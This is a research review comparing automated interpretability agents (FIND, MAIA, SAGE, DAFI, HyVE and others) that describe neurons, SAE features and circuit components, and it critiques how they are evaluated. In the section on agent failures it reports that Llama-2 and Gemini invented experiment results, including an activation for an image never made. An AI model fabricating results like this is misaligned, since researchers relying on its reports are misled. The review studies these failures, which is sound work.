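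That answer is close, but GPT-4 already had evidence against it, because a train is a ground vehicle and "train" had scored only 0.13. GPT-4 also never tried a road word that isn't a vehicle, such as "motorway", so its data could not distinguish vehicles from road travel in general. One more round of tests on these two points would probably have produced the right answer.

### What experiments add to exemplars

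FIND scores a description by how often another language model can use it to pick the matching example out of three, so guessing would be right a third of the time. Schwettmann and colleagues compared descriptions written after the explainer ran experiments from scratch, read ten fixed examples (two related to the concept and eight unrelated), or read the examples and then ran experiments.

| Success rate | Experiments only | Examples only | Examples, then experiments |
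|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, concepts | 0.56 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| GPT-4, relations | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.92 |
| GPT-3.5, concepts | 0.39 | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| GPT-3.5, relations | 0.37 | 0.64 | 0.68 |

Relations are functions such as country to capital. Some have an exception, such as returning "undefined" for every country in South America. Ten examples can easily miss the exception, and experiments raised GPT-4's success rate on relations by 18 points. On concepts, experiments did not improve on what GPT-4 achieved with examples. Experiments alone did much worse on concepts, because the models usually start with everyday words like "apple" and "dog", which get no response from a function about arachnology. The paper's introduction states that agents outperform non-interactive methods, but the table shows the opposite for concepts.

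The agents also had trouble with precise rules. GPT-4 wrote matching code for 33% of the numeric functions and 23% of the string functions, and it failed to describe 48% of all functions adequately.

*A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2024) extended the approach to vision models. Its agent, MAIA, uses GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that can read images, to write short Python programs that call tools. One tool returns the 15 images from a standard dataset that most activate a neuron. Another generates images from a written prompt with Stable Diffusion, and a third edits images. For example, MAIA can add antelope horns to a picture of a horse and compare the neuron's activation before and after.

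The group first tested MAIA on 85 synthetic neurons made from an object detector with a known target. Some respond to a single thing, such as stripes, some to either of two things, and some to one thing only when another is present, such as a dog with a leash. Human judges who saw the right answer preferred MAIA's description to MILAN's in 73% of comparisons.

For real neurons, the group measured whether a description predicts activations on new images. GPT-4 wrote image prompts from every method's descriptions, and a second copy of GPT-4 picked the seven prompts that matched each description best and the seven that matched it least. DALL-E 3 then made the images. Pooling the prompts helps expose incomplete descriptions. If a neuron responds to trains and dogs but the description only mentions trains, a picture of a dog may end up among the seven that should not activate it.

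Images matching MAIA's descriptions activated the neurons more than images matching MILAN's did, on average over 100 neurons in each of three networks. MAIA's lead over CLIP-Dissect, an older method that picks labels from a list and runs no experiments, is less clear. On the image classifier ResNet-152, MAIA's matching images had a higher average activation than CLIP-Dissect's (3.50 compared with 3.37), but so did its non-matching images (1.33 compared with 1.14). The gap between matching and non-matching images was therefore slightly smaller for MAIA (2.17) than for CLIP-Dissect (2.23). It was also smaller for MAIA on CLIP's image encoder (1.66 compared with 1.81). MAIA's clearest lead in matching activation was on the third network, DINO (1.93 compared with 0.44).

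A test on about a quarter of the neurons comes closer to isolating the effect of running experiments. When GPT-4V could only look at exemplars, images matching its descriptions had average activations of 3.53 on ResNet, 1.48 on DINO and 2.34 on CLIP. When it could make images with Stable Diffusion, the averages were 3.56, 1.98 and 3.62. Replacing Stable Diffusion with DALL-E 3 raised the ResNet and CLIP averages much further. The researchers take this as a sign that the agent is limited by the quality of its tools. But DALL-E 3 also made the test images, so part of that gain may come from practising on the same kind of picture.

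Experiments should help most when two properties always occur together in the available data. Rott Shaham and colleagues created this situation by training a classifier for four dog breeds on images in which each breed nearly always appeared against one particular background. Top images alone can't distinguish a neuron for corgis from a neuron for the corgi's usual background. MAIA tested 50 neurons on different breeds in different settings and kept 22 that seemed to respond to one breed regardless of background. A classifier that used only these neurons was right on 83.7% of test images with changed backgrounds, up from 73.1% for the original. Accuracy was 69.0% when GPT-4V captioned the top images instead and the researchers kept the 23 neurons with captions about dogs. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because MAIA's prompt defined a misleading neuron and GPT-4V was not given that definition.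 But choosing neurons by caption did no better than choosing 22 at random (70.5%).

### How agents go wrong

MAIA sometimes bases its answer on one striking result. In one run it made an underwater picture that activated the neuron more than any exemplar, stopped experimenting, and wrote a description that fitted little besides that picture. Rott Shaham and colleagues call this confirmation bias. They may have encouraged it by instructing the agent in the prompt to update its hypotheses only if activations are higher than in earlier experiments. Under this rule, the agent wouldn't revise a description when an image that fits it fails to activate the neuron, even though that result shows the description is too broad.

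To limit this bias, MAIA can have a second copy of GPT-4V describe the active regions of an image without knowing the current hypotheses. The group still found that the agent needs human supervision to catch the bias and to catch conclusions drawn from too few tests.

The experiments can also fail without the agent noticing. Stable Diffusion may well draw a flag when the agent requests a flagpole without one, and the agent then attributes the activation to the wrong thing. The editing tool often removes the wrong object or nothing at all, so MAIA's prompt includes an instruction to replace objects instead of deleting them. Text agents don't have this problem, because the subject model receives exactly the text they write.

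Weak models sometimes invent results instead of running experiments. Llama-2 often made up the outputs of FIND's functions. When Rott Shaham and colleagues replaced GPT-4V with Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro, the model reported an activation of 14.21 for a picture of a cat it had never made. Later systems use the same experimental loop with different models. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) uses Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and *AnyBottle* (2026) runs the MAIA loop for up to 25 rounds with vision-language models small enough to run locally.

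### Results on SAE features

SAGE applies the loop to SAE features in language models, using GPT-5 for all four roles. The explainer reads the top ten exemplars and proposes several hypotheses, the designer writes a test text for each, the analyser reads the activations, and the reviewer checks whether the evidence is sufficient. SAGE drops a hypothesis that fails repeatedly. If several unrelated hypotheses survive, the final description includes them all, which suits polysemantic features.

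Han and colleagues compared this with one-shot descriptions that GPT-5 wrote from the same exemplars through Neuronpedia's pipeline. They sampled ten features from each of four layers in three models. Generative accuracy, as in the SAEExplainer study, is the share of sentences written from the description that activate the feature strongly. Predictive accuracy is the simulation score on held-out texts with high, medium and low activations. Averaged over the four layers, the results are:

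| Subject model | Generative, one-shot | Generative, SAGE | Predictive, one-shot | Predictive, SAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.31 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.17 | 0.40 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.42 | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.74 |

The gain in generative accuracy is very large, and SAGE was ahead in all 12 layers. This gain is expected, because SAGE accepts a hypothesis when a text written to match it strongly activates the feature, and generative accuracy repeats this test with new sentences. A description that is too narrow passes both tests. Predictive accuracy is a more independent check, on which the average gain is about 0.07, with almost none on Qwen.

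Description length may explain some of that. The one-shot descriptions are ordinary phrases, while one of SAGE's begins "m-final subword detector (case-/domain-agnostic) with vowel+m hierarchy". A simulator can use all this detail, but it may not help a human reader much.

Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026), in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, make the negative tests a fixed part of the procedure. For each hypothesis, their agent writes 12 texts that should activate the feature and 12 similar ones that should not. It scores the hypothesis on seven measures, including detection, fuzzing and the difference in activation between the two sets of texts. It then looks at the weakest scores and writes a revised hypothesis, up to four times. The description with the best average rank wins. If two descriptions with different meanings do about equally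 well, the system reports both and marks the feature as polysemantic. (NeuronScope, another agent, is designed specifically for polysemantic neurons.)

One feature of Gemma-2-2B had a one-shot description about expressions of knowledge and understanding in technology and troubleshooting. All four revisions improved on it by adding informal French, which does appear in the top texts. But the ranking among the revisions looks close to random. The winner mentions informal French syntax and phrases in discussions of technology and troubleshooting, and its positive texts activated the feature more than its negative texts by 2.53 standard deviations. Another revision has almost the same meaning, but its difference was −0.72, so its negative texts activated the feature more. Twelve texts of each kind are apparently too few to rank similar descriptions.

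The fuzzing measure adds to the noise. The system marks one or two random tokens in an active text and gives the description a higher score if a judge agrees that these tokens caused the activation. Random tokens usually aren't the cause, so an accurate description should often score badly. In the French example, the winning description scored 0.75 on this measure and all the others scored zero.

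The headline result is that a revised description scored higher than the one-shot description for 63.5% of Gemma-2 features with GPT-4o-mini as the agent's model, 79.2% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83.3% with Claude 4 Sonnet, though Claude described only 60 features. But each feature had four revisions, and only one had to beat the one-shot description. If all five descriptions were equally good and their scores varied independently, a revision would score highest 80% of the time. Similar revisions tend to get similar scores, which lowers this figure, to 50% in the extreme case where all four scores are identical. The Gemini and Claude results are therefore compatible with either a real improvement or none. Average scores before and after revision would have been much more informative.

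### Finding the component in the first place

All of these agents start from a component somebody has picked, but researchers more often start from a question, such as which features relate to Spanish. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando built a second loop for such questions. It runs the subject model on several hundred prompts per category and records every feature's activations. It then groups prompts with similar activations and tests whether each feature is more active in one group than in the rest. To pass, a feature must show a reasonably large difference and meet a strict significance threshold, corrected for the number of tests. A language model then screens the features that pass.

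The screening kept 30 of the 753 features that the search returned for Germanic languages, and 6 of the 3,394 for Arabic and Hebrew. The remaining features were significantly more active on prompts from their own category than on random ones. This is an easy test to pass, because the system had selected these features for separating the categories.

A harder test uses neurons that people had already studied. Leo Gao and colleagues had trained transformers on Python code with most of the weights forced to zero, which makes individual neurons easier to interpret. They had traced by hand how one of these models closes a string with the right quotation mark, and identified four important neurons in its first layer. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando ran their search on the same model with 16 categories of Python code. The search found two of the four neurons. Neuron 863 was the top marker for double-quoted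 strings, and neuron 2790 was a high-ranking marker for single-quoted ones.

The search missed neuron 985 because that neuron fires on both kinds of quote and so can't separate the two categories. It missed the fourth neuron, 460, because that neuron is in a part of the model that the search did not measure. The first miss also reflects a limit of the method. A neuron that detects quotation marks in general matters for closing a string, but a search for differences between categories will overlook it unless one category is code without quotes and the comparison groups the two kinds of string together.

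The researchers contrast the search, which took under two minutes, with roughly a day of work by hand. But the manual analysis also involved working out what the neurons do together, and the search started with separate categories for single and double quotes, so someone had already chosen the distinction to look for. The agent then described the top neurons from 14 categories, and its descriptions predicted activity on new prompts with an average accuracy of 75%.

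### Experiments, extra attempts or selection?

An agent differs from a one-shot explainer in at least three ways. It sees the results of experiments, it writes more candidate descriptions, and it usually returns the one with the best score. The last two are possible without an agent. For Transluce's neurons, writing 25 one-shot candidates and keeping the best raised scores considerably, although the explainer saw no experimental results.

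The budgets also differ widely. With GPT-4o-mini, Marin-Llobet and Ferrando's agent made 13 calls and used about 17,000 tokens per feature, compared with one call and 727 tokens for the one-shot description. The agent's price was $0.0061 per feature, 34 times that of the one-shot description. For Transluce, scoring added about a third to the cost of writing candidates. At that ratio, the agent's budget would pay for writing and scoring about 25 one-shot candidates, the number Transluce used. SAGE uses far more tokens. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Input to Output*, reran it on 100 Gemma features and measured 796,000 tokens per feature, about 14 times what Transluce's explainer used to write 25 candidates.

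Neither SAGE nor the Marin-Llobet and Ferrando agent has been compared with a one-shot explainer on the same budget. SAGE's only ablation varied the number of starting hypotheses. Going from five to fifteen raised predictive accuracy only from 0.648 to 0.667, so more initial guesses are not enough to explain SAGE's gain. The ablation did not test an agent that wrote the same number of revisions without seeing any activations.

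Liu and colleagues' own agent, DAFI, provides the closest thing to an equal-cost comparison, though between agents. It runs on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open model, and describes a feature's effect on the output as well as its inputs. For the inputs, a language model writes texts that fit the description and texts that fall just outside it. If A is the share of the first kind that activate the feature and B is the share of the second kind that don't, the score is their harmonic mean,

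2AB / (A + B).

Unlike generative accuracy, this score penalises narrow descriptions. If the description is "cafés in Paris" but the feature responds to Paris in general, A is 1. But texts about Parisian bridges also activate the feature, and if they lower B to 0.4, the score is 0.57.

| System | Input score | Tokens per feature (millions) | Features tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAGE | 78.3 | 0.80 | 100 |
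| DAFI, before refinement | 82.1 | – | 100 |
| DAFI, after refinement | 91.4 | 0.76 | 100 |
| Claude Code, restricted budget | 84.0 | 3.08 | 25 |
| Claude Code, no limit | 94.0 | 13.30 | 25 |

DAFI scored higher than SAGE with slightly fewer tokens. Even DAFI's first hypothesis, before any refinement, scored higher than SAGE's final description. This may be because SAGE was not designed to maximize this score. Still, it shows that two systems can differ considerably before either has used results from its experiments. Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, slightly outscored DAFI with simple instructions, no task-specific design and no budget limit, but it used about 17 times as many tokens.

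Refinement raised DAFI's own score by 9.3 points, but the agent had used the same kind of score to decide what to revise and when to stop. With up to ten rounds and new test texts, some descriptions will pass by luck, so the true gain is probably smaller.

No one appears to have repeated FIND, MAIA, SAGE or the Marin-Llobet and Ferrando agent on a model released since mid-2026. Liu and colleagues' study uses GPT-5.6 Sol, but only as a second judge of the descriptions of outputs and of how inputs and outputs are connected. Stronger models might make each experiment more informative. They might equally write better one-shot descriptions, leaving less for experiments to correct, as GPT-4 did on FIND's concepts.

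### What an equal-cost comparison would need

A fair test would give the one-shot explainer and the agent the same model, exemplars and amount of compute. The explainer would write many varied candidates, while the agent would run experiments and propose hypotheses. The same score on validation texts would select the best description from each method, so any remaining difference would have little to do with selection.

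A third group would test whether the agent uses what it observes. In this group, the same agent would receive the activations of some other feature, so it would write and revise just as much but learn nothing true about the feature it is describing. If its descriptions were nearly as good, the benefit would come from extra attempts. Chen's test with shuffled descriptions works on the same principle.

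The final scores would have to come from texts that neither method had used, including real texts from the whole range of activations and texts that narrowly fit or narrowly fail to fit the description. Researchers would report the average difference in score per feature, because win rates depend on how many candidate descriptions each method submits. An agent from SPAR, a mentoring programme for AI safety research, has at least been compared directly with a one-shot pipeline, but it only matched the pipeline's performance.

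The result would also depend on how many features need describing. Searching a corpus for exemplars takes little compute per feature for a whole dictionary, but it can take most of the total compute for a handful of features. DAFI can do without the corpus by placing each token of the vocabulary in a short template, such as "The" followed by the token, and reading the feature's activation. Its first hypotheses then scored 72.7, compared with 82.1 from Neuronpedia's exemplars, but after refinement the scores were 88.5 and 91.4. Experiments made up for most of the missing evidence, so an agent may need less compute when a researcher wants to understand ten features of a new SAE.

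## Can agents explain the parts of a circuit?

An agent that describes a single neuron or feature mostly has to find out which texts activate it. A part of a circuit works with other parts, so its description also has to cover its role in the circuit. Researchers usually split this work into finding the circuit and explaining it. To find a circuit, a program knocks out or patches components one at a time, or estimates each one's influence from gradients. This produces a list such as "layer 9, head 9; layer 10, head 0", which doesn't explain what each component does. In the two main studies of circuit agents, the agent receives the finished list and only has to explain the components.

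### What a role looks like

The best-known circuit performs indirect object identification (IOI). Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the small language model GPT-2 small favours "Mary". In 2022, Wang and colleagues traced this behaviour to 26 attention heads. A head attends to the earlier positions from which it copies information. The main groups of heads have these roles:

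| Group | What its heads do in the example |
|---|---|
| Duplicate-token heads | At the second "John", attend to the first one and record the repetition |
| Previous-token and induction heads | Detect the same repetition by a longer route |
| S-inhibition heads | Attend to the second "John" and turn the name movers away from that name |
| Name movers | At the final "to", attend to "Mary" and raise its score |
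| Negative name movers | Lower the score of the name they attend to |

Layer 9, head 9 is a name mover. Its attention pattern shows that it attends to "Mary", but explaining why it doesn't attend to "John" requires looking at other heads.

### An agent on six published circuits

Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, tested an agent on six circuits that researchers had already explained. Three members of the group had also worked on MAIA. Two of the circuits perform IOI, one in GPT-2 small and one in Pythia-160M. The other four complete acronyms, choose a year later than a given one, recall the colour of an object, and recall which object is in which box. The largest model studied was LLaMA-7B.

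The agent, based on Claude Opus 4.1, studied one component at a time with three tools. The first showed how much an attention head attended to each token. The second was the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to a component's output to show which tokens that output makes more likely. The third was activation patching, which the prompt required the agent to use. After each batch of results, the agent wrote two to five hypotheses and designed experiments to choose between them. After the agent had studied every component, a language model grouped the components by function.

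In a run on layer 9, head 9, the agent found that the head put 81% to 87% of its attention on the recipient's name. To test whether this depended on verbs of giving, it tried the prompt "Sarah and Michael went to the park. Sarah talked to". It also swapped the order of the names, added a third person, and replaced the people with a company and a client. It finally described the head as promoting the name of the person who isn't acting.

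This description is close to the published role, but it attributes identifying the recipient to this head, when the S-inhibition heads do much of that. An agent that studies heads one at a time can easily make this mistake. In its full answer, the agent also claimed that the head's specialisation "makes evolutionary sense", which none of the experiments had tested.

The agent made 6,382 tool calls, and its explanations appeared competitive with those of the human experts. But the agent had no consistent advantage over a one-shot baseline. Either its experiments added little, or what they added couldn't be measured by comparing its explanations with published answers. Haklay and colleagues think this comparison has serious faults.

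### Problems with grading against published answers

The published answers are sometimes doubtful. One head that researchers labelled a previous-token head attended most to the previous token in only 42% of cases. An agent that reported this accurately could lose marks for it.

Haklay and colleagues looked more closely at the box circuit, which answers prompts like "The apple is in Box F, the computer is in Box Q... Box F contains the". The original analysis of the circuit labeled 40 heads "value fetchers", which should attend to the correct object and copy it. On 500 examples, only 12 of the 40 heads attended most to the correct object more than half the time. One head did so in 2% of examples. For five of the heads, the logit lens ranked an incorrect object from the prompt first in more than half of the examples. A head might contribute to the right answer without attending to it most,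 so the label isn't necessarily wrong for the other 28 heads, but it seems to be a loose description of the group.

Comparing final answers also ignores how the agent reached them. An agent that tests its hypothesis on companies and clients gets the same score as one that guesses correctly from the first results. *The Story is Not the Science* addresses this problem for interpretability research in general, using an agent that examines a project's code and data as well as its paper.

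The most damaging problem is that the model may have memorized the answer. When the group asked Claude about the IOI circuit without giving it any tools, it correctly listed all three name movers, all four S-inhibition heads and all four induction heads by layer and number. GPT-5, which judged the agent's answers, also recalled parts of the circuit, with some errors.

This was hard to spot from the agent's work. Claude never mentioned recognising the task, most of its explanations were worded differently from the original paper's, and some were wrong even though it had memorised the right answer. The clearest sign was a one-shot answer that used the phrase "name mover".

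A model can also guess what a circuit's parts do. Claude didn't recognise the box circuit, but it suggested that early heads link objects to boxes, later heads identify which box the question is about, and the last heads fetch the object. The published analysis found broadly the same thing. Few circuits have been studied closely, and most of those perform tasks for which a sensible person could invent a similar algorithm.

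### Scrambling the evidence

To find out whether Claude used its experimental results, Haklay and colleagues mixed them with noise. For each result on the IOI task, they made a scrambled copy with the same numbers in random order, and gave the model

(1 − α) × original + α × scrambled.

α measures how degraded the evidence is, from 0 (intact) to 1 (useless). The tests covered α = 0 and values from 0.5 to 1, with three random seeds. Both the agent and the one-shot baseline did about as well as usual up to α = 0.7 and much worse above that.

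The drop shows that the agent relied at least partly on the evidence. It knew which layer and head it was studying, so it could have recited the published role from memory however bad the evidence was.

The lack of a drop for α below 0.7 is harder to interpret, because much of the signal remains at that noise level. Suppose a head puts 87% of its attention on the recipient. At α = 0.7, the recipient's name still gets about 26% (0.3 × 87%), and a random token gets about 61%. That would be misleading in one prompt, but over several prompts the false peak would move while the recipient stayed at 26%, and a careful reader could find the pattern.

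The drop also doesn't show that Claude could have worked out the roles without having read about them. It may have used the results to recognise a name mover and then supplied the rest from memory, which scrambled results would also have prevented. The prompt also told the agent to base its conclusions only on experimental results, so a model that followed this instruction would report nonsense when the results were scrambled, whatever it remembered. The test shows that the agent's explanations depended on the results, but a circuit that nobody has written about would be a better test of whether it can work out the roles from the results alone.

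### Swapping heads

Haklay and colleagues also proposed a score that needs no published answer. If two heads do the same job, one should be able to replace the other. A head's weights divide into a part that determines where it attends (the KQ circuit) and a part that determines what it copies from there (the OV circuit). The researchers swapped these parts between two heads, one part at a time, and measured how much the model's next-token probabilities changed. The distance between heads h₁ and h₂ is

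dist(h₁, h₂) = ½ × [√JSD_KQ(h₁, h₂) + √JSD_OV(h₁, h₂)].

JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ and is zero when they are identical. For example, a name mover and a negative name mover attend to the same names but have opposite effects. If swapping their KQ parts gave a divergence of 0.01 and swapping their OV parts gave 0.25, their distance would be ½ × (√0.01 + √0.25) = 0.3.

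The silhouette score then measures how well a grouping fits these distances. For each head, let a be its average distance to the other heads in its group, and b its average distance to the heads in the nearest other group. Its score is

(b − a) / max(a, b),

and the grouping's score is the average over all heads. It ranges from −1 to 1, and is positive when heads are closer to their own group than to any other. The researchers measured the distances on 40 examples per task:

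| Circuit | Random | Experts | Agent, average | One-shot, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | −0.08 |
| IOI, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.00 |
| Coloured objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Objects in boxes | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 |

(The circuit for comparing years is missing, presumably because its published analysis has only one group of heads.)

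The experts' groupings scored higher than random ones on every circuit, so the score carries some information about a grouping's quality. The score also increased with agreement with the published groups on four of the five circuits, though on Pythia the correlation was practically zero. The agent did better than the one-shot baseline on the two IOI circuits and worse on the other three, so it again showed no consistent gain.

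Even the experts' scores are low. A score of 0.21 means that the nearest other group is only about a quarter farther from a head than the head's own group is. For coloured objects, the experts scored 0.02, no better than the one-shot baseline. Either those published groups aren't very distinct, or swapping weights is a poor way to tell them apart.

The score may also be unreliable. Two heads that hardly affect the output will seem interchangeable whatever they do, because swapping them changes little. Heads that do the same job in different layers may seem different, because each depends on the form that information has at its own layer. The score also measures only the grouping, not the descriptions. If the agent put all the name movers together but described them as punctuation detectors, its silhouette score would be as good as the experts'. Haklay and colleagues call the method a proof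 of concept.

### Grouping without experiments

Sorting components into groups may not need an agent. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, gave a language model existing descriptions of a circuit's components and had it group the components directly. The circuits were represented as attribution graphs, which are diagrams of components and their estimated influence on each other. On 100 questions that require an intermediate step, such as going from Dallas to Texas before naming the state's capital, the method found a group for that step in 97. By automated measures, its groups were as interpretable as those of human annotators. But recognizing a step such as "Texas" from existing descriptions is much easier than working out what an undescribed attention head does.

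*ADAG* groups neurons by measured effects instead of wording. For each pair of neurons, it computes how similar their inputs are and how similar their effects on the output are, then takes the harmonic mean of the two similarities, which is low if either is low. This keeps apart neurons that respond to the same thing but push the output in different directions. With 16 groups on the state-capitals task, only 0.1% of pairs within a group had entirely opposite effects, compared with 14.4% for k-means, a standard clustering method.

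Agents can also start from a finished graph. In *Circuit Oracle*, Tan, Kabir and colleagues built a system of several agents that follows a graph's connections to answer questions about it, such as whether a prediction depends on spurious features.

### Circuits with known answers

Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, avoided the memory problem by using circuits with no published explanation. They started from 84 small transformers in an existing collection, InterpBench. Each was built from a short program, such as one that counts or sorts tokens. A compiler turned the program into a transformer, and further training produced a more natural-looking network in which known components still implement known lines of the program. The researchers traced each component back to its line and wrote down its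 role. They left out the collection's two IOI models because agents might remember that circuit.

The resulting benchmark, *AgenticInterpBench*, has 163 components. The agent must describe each component and give it one of five tags. An indicator detects a property of a token, a mapper transforms a value at one position, and a combiner merges several signals. An aggregator summarises many positions, for example by counting, and a router copies content from one position to another. The agent must also work out what the whole circuit does, given five examples of inputs and outputs.

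One circuit computes the fraction of tokens so far that are "x", so its output for "c, x, a" is 0, 1/2, 1/3. Khan and colleagues used their agent, HyVE (short for Hypothesize, Validate, Explain), running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, to explain the circuit's first MLP. HyVE found that the MLP's output for "x" differed from its outputs for other tokens by about 2.65, while those differed from each other by at most 0.07. It guessed that the MLP detects "x". To test this, it replaced the output for "x" with the output for another token and then did the reverse, and the circuit's answer changed almost exactly as if the token itself had changed. HyVE's tag for the MLP ("indicator") and its description were both right.

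The circuit's second component, an attention head, was harder to explain. An agent described the head as attending mainly to the "x" positions to compute the fraction. In fact, it attends equally to all positions so far and averages a signal that is 1 for "x" and 0 otherwise. A head that attended only to "x" couldn't compute the fraction, because it would average only ones and always get 1. The judges gave the agent's description half marks.

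HyVE's results on the whole benchmark were:

| | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3-Coder-30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct tag | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| Description quality | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| Whole task correct | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.25 |
| Code that ran without error | 0.52 | 0.93 | 0.80 | 0.62 |
| API cost | $77 | $148 | $34 | self-hosted |

Two language models graded each description as wrong (0), partly right (0.5) or right (1), and the lower grade counted. Their grades agreed well with those of human judges.

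The tag scores are less impressive than they look, because a component's type is often enough to guess its tag. In this benchmark, all the aggregators and routers are attention heads, and everything else is an MLP. Of the 120 MLPs, 72 are mappers, and of the 43 heads, 32 are aggregators. Labeling every MLP a mapper and every head an aggregator would therefore be right for 104 of the 163 components, or 64%, without any experiments. Qwen's 67% is only 3 points higher, and even Claude's 79% is only 15 points higher.

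The task scores are also inflated, because a good model can often guess the task from the five examples. HyVE's prompt tells it to trust the examples over what it found inside the network if the two conflict. Description quality is the most informative of the three scores, and on it the best model averaged only slightly above "partly right".

### Where validation broke down

Khan and colleagues then removed parts of the procedure. Without the observation stage, HyVE had to form a hypothesis before measuring anything, and without the validation stage, its first hypothesis became the final answer.

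| | Description: full | No observation | No validation | Task: full | No observation | No validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.60 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.75 | 0.57 | 0.65 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.59 | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.69 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.24 |

Validation raised description quality by six or seven points for Claude and Gemini, but only by about one point for GPT-5.4 and Qwen. These gains are modest for the most resource-intensive kind of evidence. Part of them may come from extra attempts, since the shortened versions were given no additional calls to replace the missing stage.

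The stronger models rarely went wrong in forming hypotheses from their observations. For 17 components, one of the researchers rated how well each hypothesis followed from the agent's observations, on a scale from 0 to 2. All three closed models averaged 1.94. Qwen averaged 1.41, because it tended to add details it had not observed.

The planned tests were weaker. Human raters judged, on the same scale, whether each test would support or refute the hypothesis. GPT-5.4 averaged 1.71, Gemini 1.41, Claude 1.24 and Qwen 0.71. A typical half-adequate plan, for the head that averages the "x" signals, was to replace the head's output with its mean and see whether the answer got worse. That can show that the head is needed to compute the fraction, but not whether its attention is even or only on "x", which is what the agent got wrong. The raters often disagreed about these plans, so small differences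 between models mean little.

GPT-5.4 wrote the best plans, but only 52% of its code ran without error, compared with 93% of Claude's. The errors were mostly ordinary programming mistakes, such as arrays of the wrong shape, misused library functions, and positions off by one because the agent did not count the marker at the start of the text. HyVE could try to run code up to five times per stage and go through up to three rounds of hypotheses. If it still had no supported hypothesis, it kept the last one as a tentative explanation. GPT-5.4 left more components unresolved in this way than Claude or Gemini, which probably explains why its validation stage added so little. Better tools might fix many of these failures without a better model.

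HyVE always had to attempt an intervention. Khan and colleagues also gave 31 of the circuits to Claude Code, using the same model but no prescribed procedure. It intervened in only 15 cases, relied on observation alone in 12, and inferred the task from the examples without loading the network in the other four. HyVE wrote better descriptions and chose more correct tags, but the two systems identified the whole task equally often (77%), so that score doesn't show whether a system ran causal tests.

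### Three-number addition in Llama

These 84 networks are tiny, and their circuits average two components each. So Khan and colleagues also tried HyVE on Llama-3-8B, using a circuit for sums of the form A + B + C that Mamidanna and colleagues found in 2025. They chose ten components and worked out reference roles themselves by intervening on 99 sums that the model gets right. For example, the head that carries A to the end of the prompt puts 98% of its attention on A, and knocking it out cuts accuracy from 100% to 19%.

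Four of the ten components were included as decoys. The logit lens makes them look important because their outputs point towards the answer, but removing any one of them hardly affects accuracy. For example, the last MLP had the correct answer among its top five tokens in 57% of cases, but the model got 99% of the sums right with that MLP removed.

| Model | Right | Partly right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
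| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 2 | 7 |

In one of Claude's successes, an experiment corrected a description that attention patterns alone would have supported. Head 1 in layer 16 attends mostly to C, and Claude first hypothesized that it was the main head carrying C. Knocking it out had no effect. Claude then guessed that the head was a backup and removed it together with two other heads that carry C, and accuracy fell sharply. In the researchers' own measurements, the model got 41% of sums right without the other two heads and 12% without all three.

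Gemini's result is surprising because it had written the best descriptions of the small circuits. According to Khan and colleagues, it often treated a signal in the logit lens as proof of a causal role. The traps can't fully explain the result, because at least three of its seven wrong answers concern other components. The test covered only ten components, so the ranking of the models could easily change on another circuit. But a good score on small artificial networks evidently doesn't guarantee good descriptions of a real one.

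The reference roles also have limits. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) warns that accuracy is a coarse measure near its ceiling, and that knocking out a head isn't by itself evidence for a specific role. Llama starts at 100% on these 99 sums, so a component can weaken the right answer's lead considerably before accuracy changes. Removing the layer 29 MLP, one of the traps, doesn't lower accuracy. Yet when the researchers patched in its activation from a different sum, the logit of that sum's answer rose by about 1.3 relative to the right answer's, although the model's choice never changed. "Redundant" fairly describes the MLP's effect on accuracy, but an agent that reported a small contribution to the answer would also have had some evidence.

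## How much of a component's activity does a description capture?

Neuronpedia labels one SAE feature as responding to instructions for web development. The label could mean only that some of the texts that activate the feature are about web development, or it could mean that the feature activates on all such texts and no others. Anyone who takes the feature's inactivity as evidence that a text isn't about web development relies on the stronger reading. He et al. generated texts from the label, and none of them activated the feature. Their own explainer described the feature as responding to the Dart programming language and to specific objects such as "package:flutter". Texts generated from that description activated it strongly.

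The strong reading makes two claims, and each has its own measure:

precision = (inputs that fit the description and activate the component) / (inputs that fit the description)

recall = (inputs that fit the description and activate the component) / (inputs that activate the component)

Suppose a neuron responds to every European capital and nothing else. The description "the city of Paris" has perfect precision, because every mention of Paris activates the neuron, but low recall, because Rome and Vienna activate it too. "Places in Europe" has perfect recall but low precision, because most places in Europe are not capitals. A description meets the strong reading only if its precision and recall are both 1.

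*Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (McCann, 2026) reports that the same explanation can fit many distinct sparse autoencoder (SAE) features. Unless those features activate on exactly the same inputs, the explanation must be inexact about when most of them activate.

### Testing GPT-4's best descriptions

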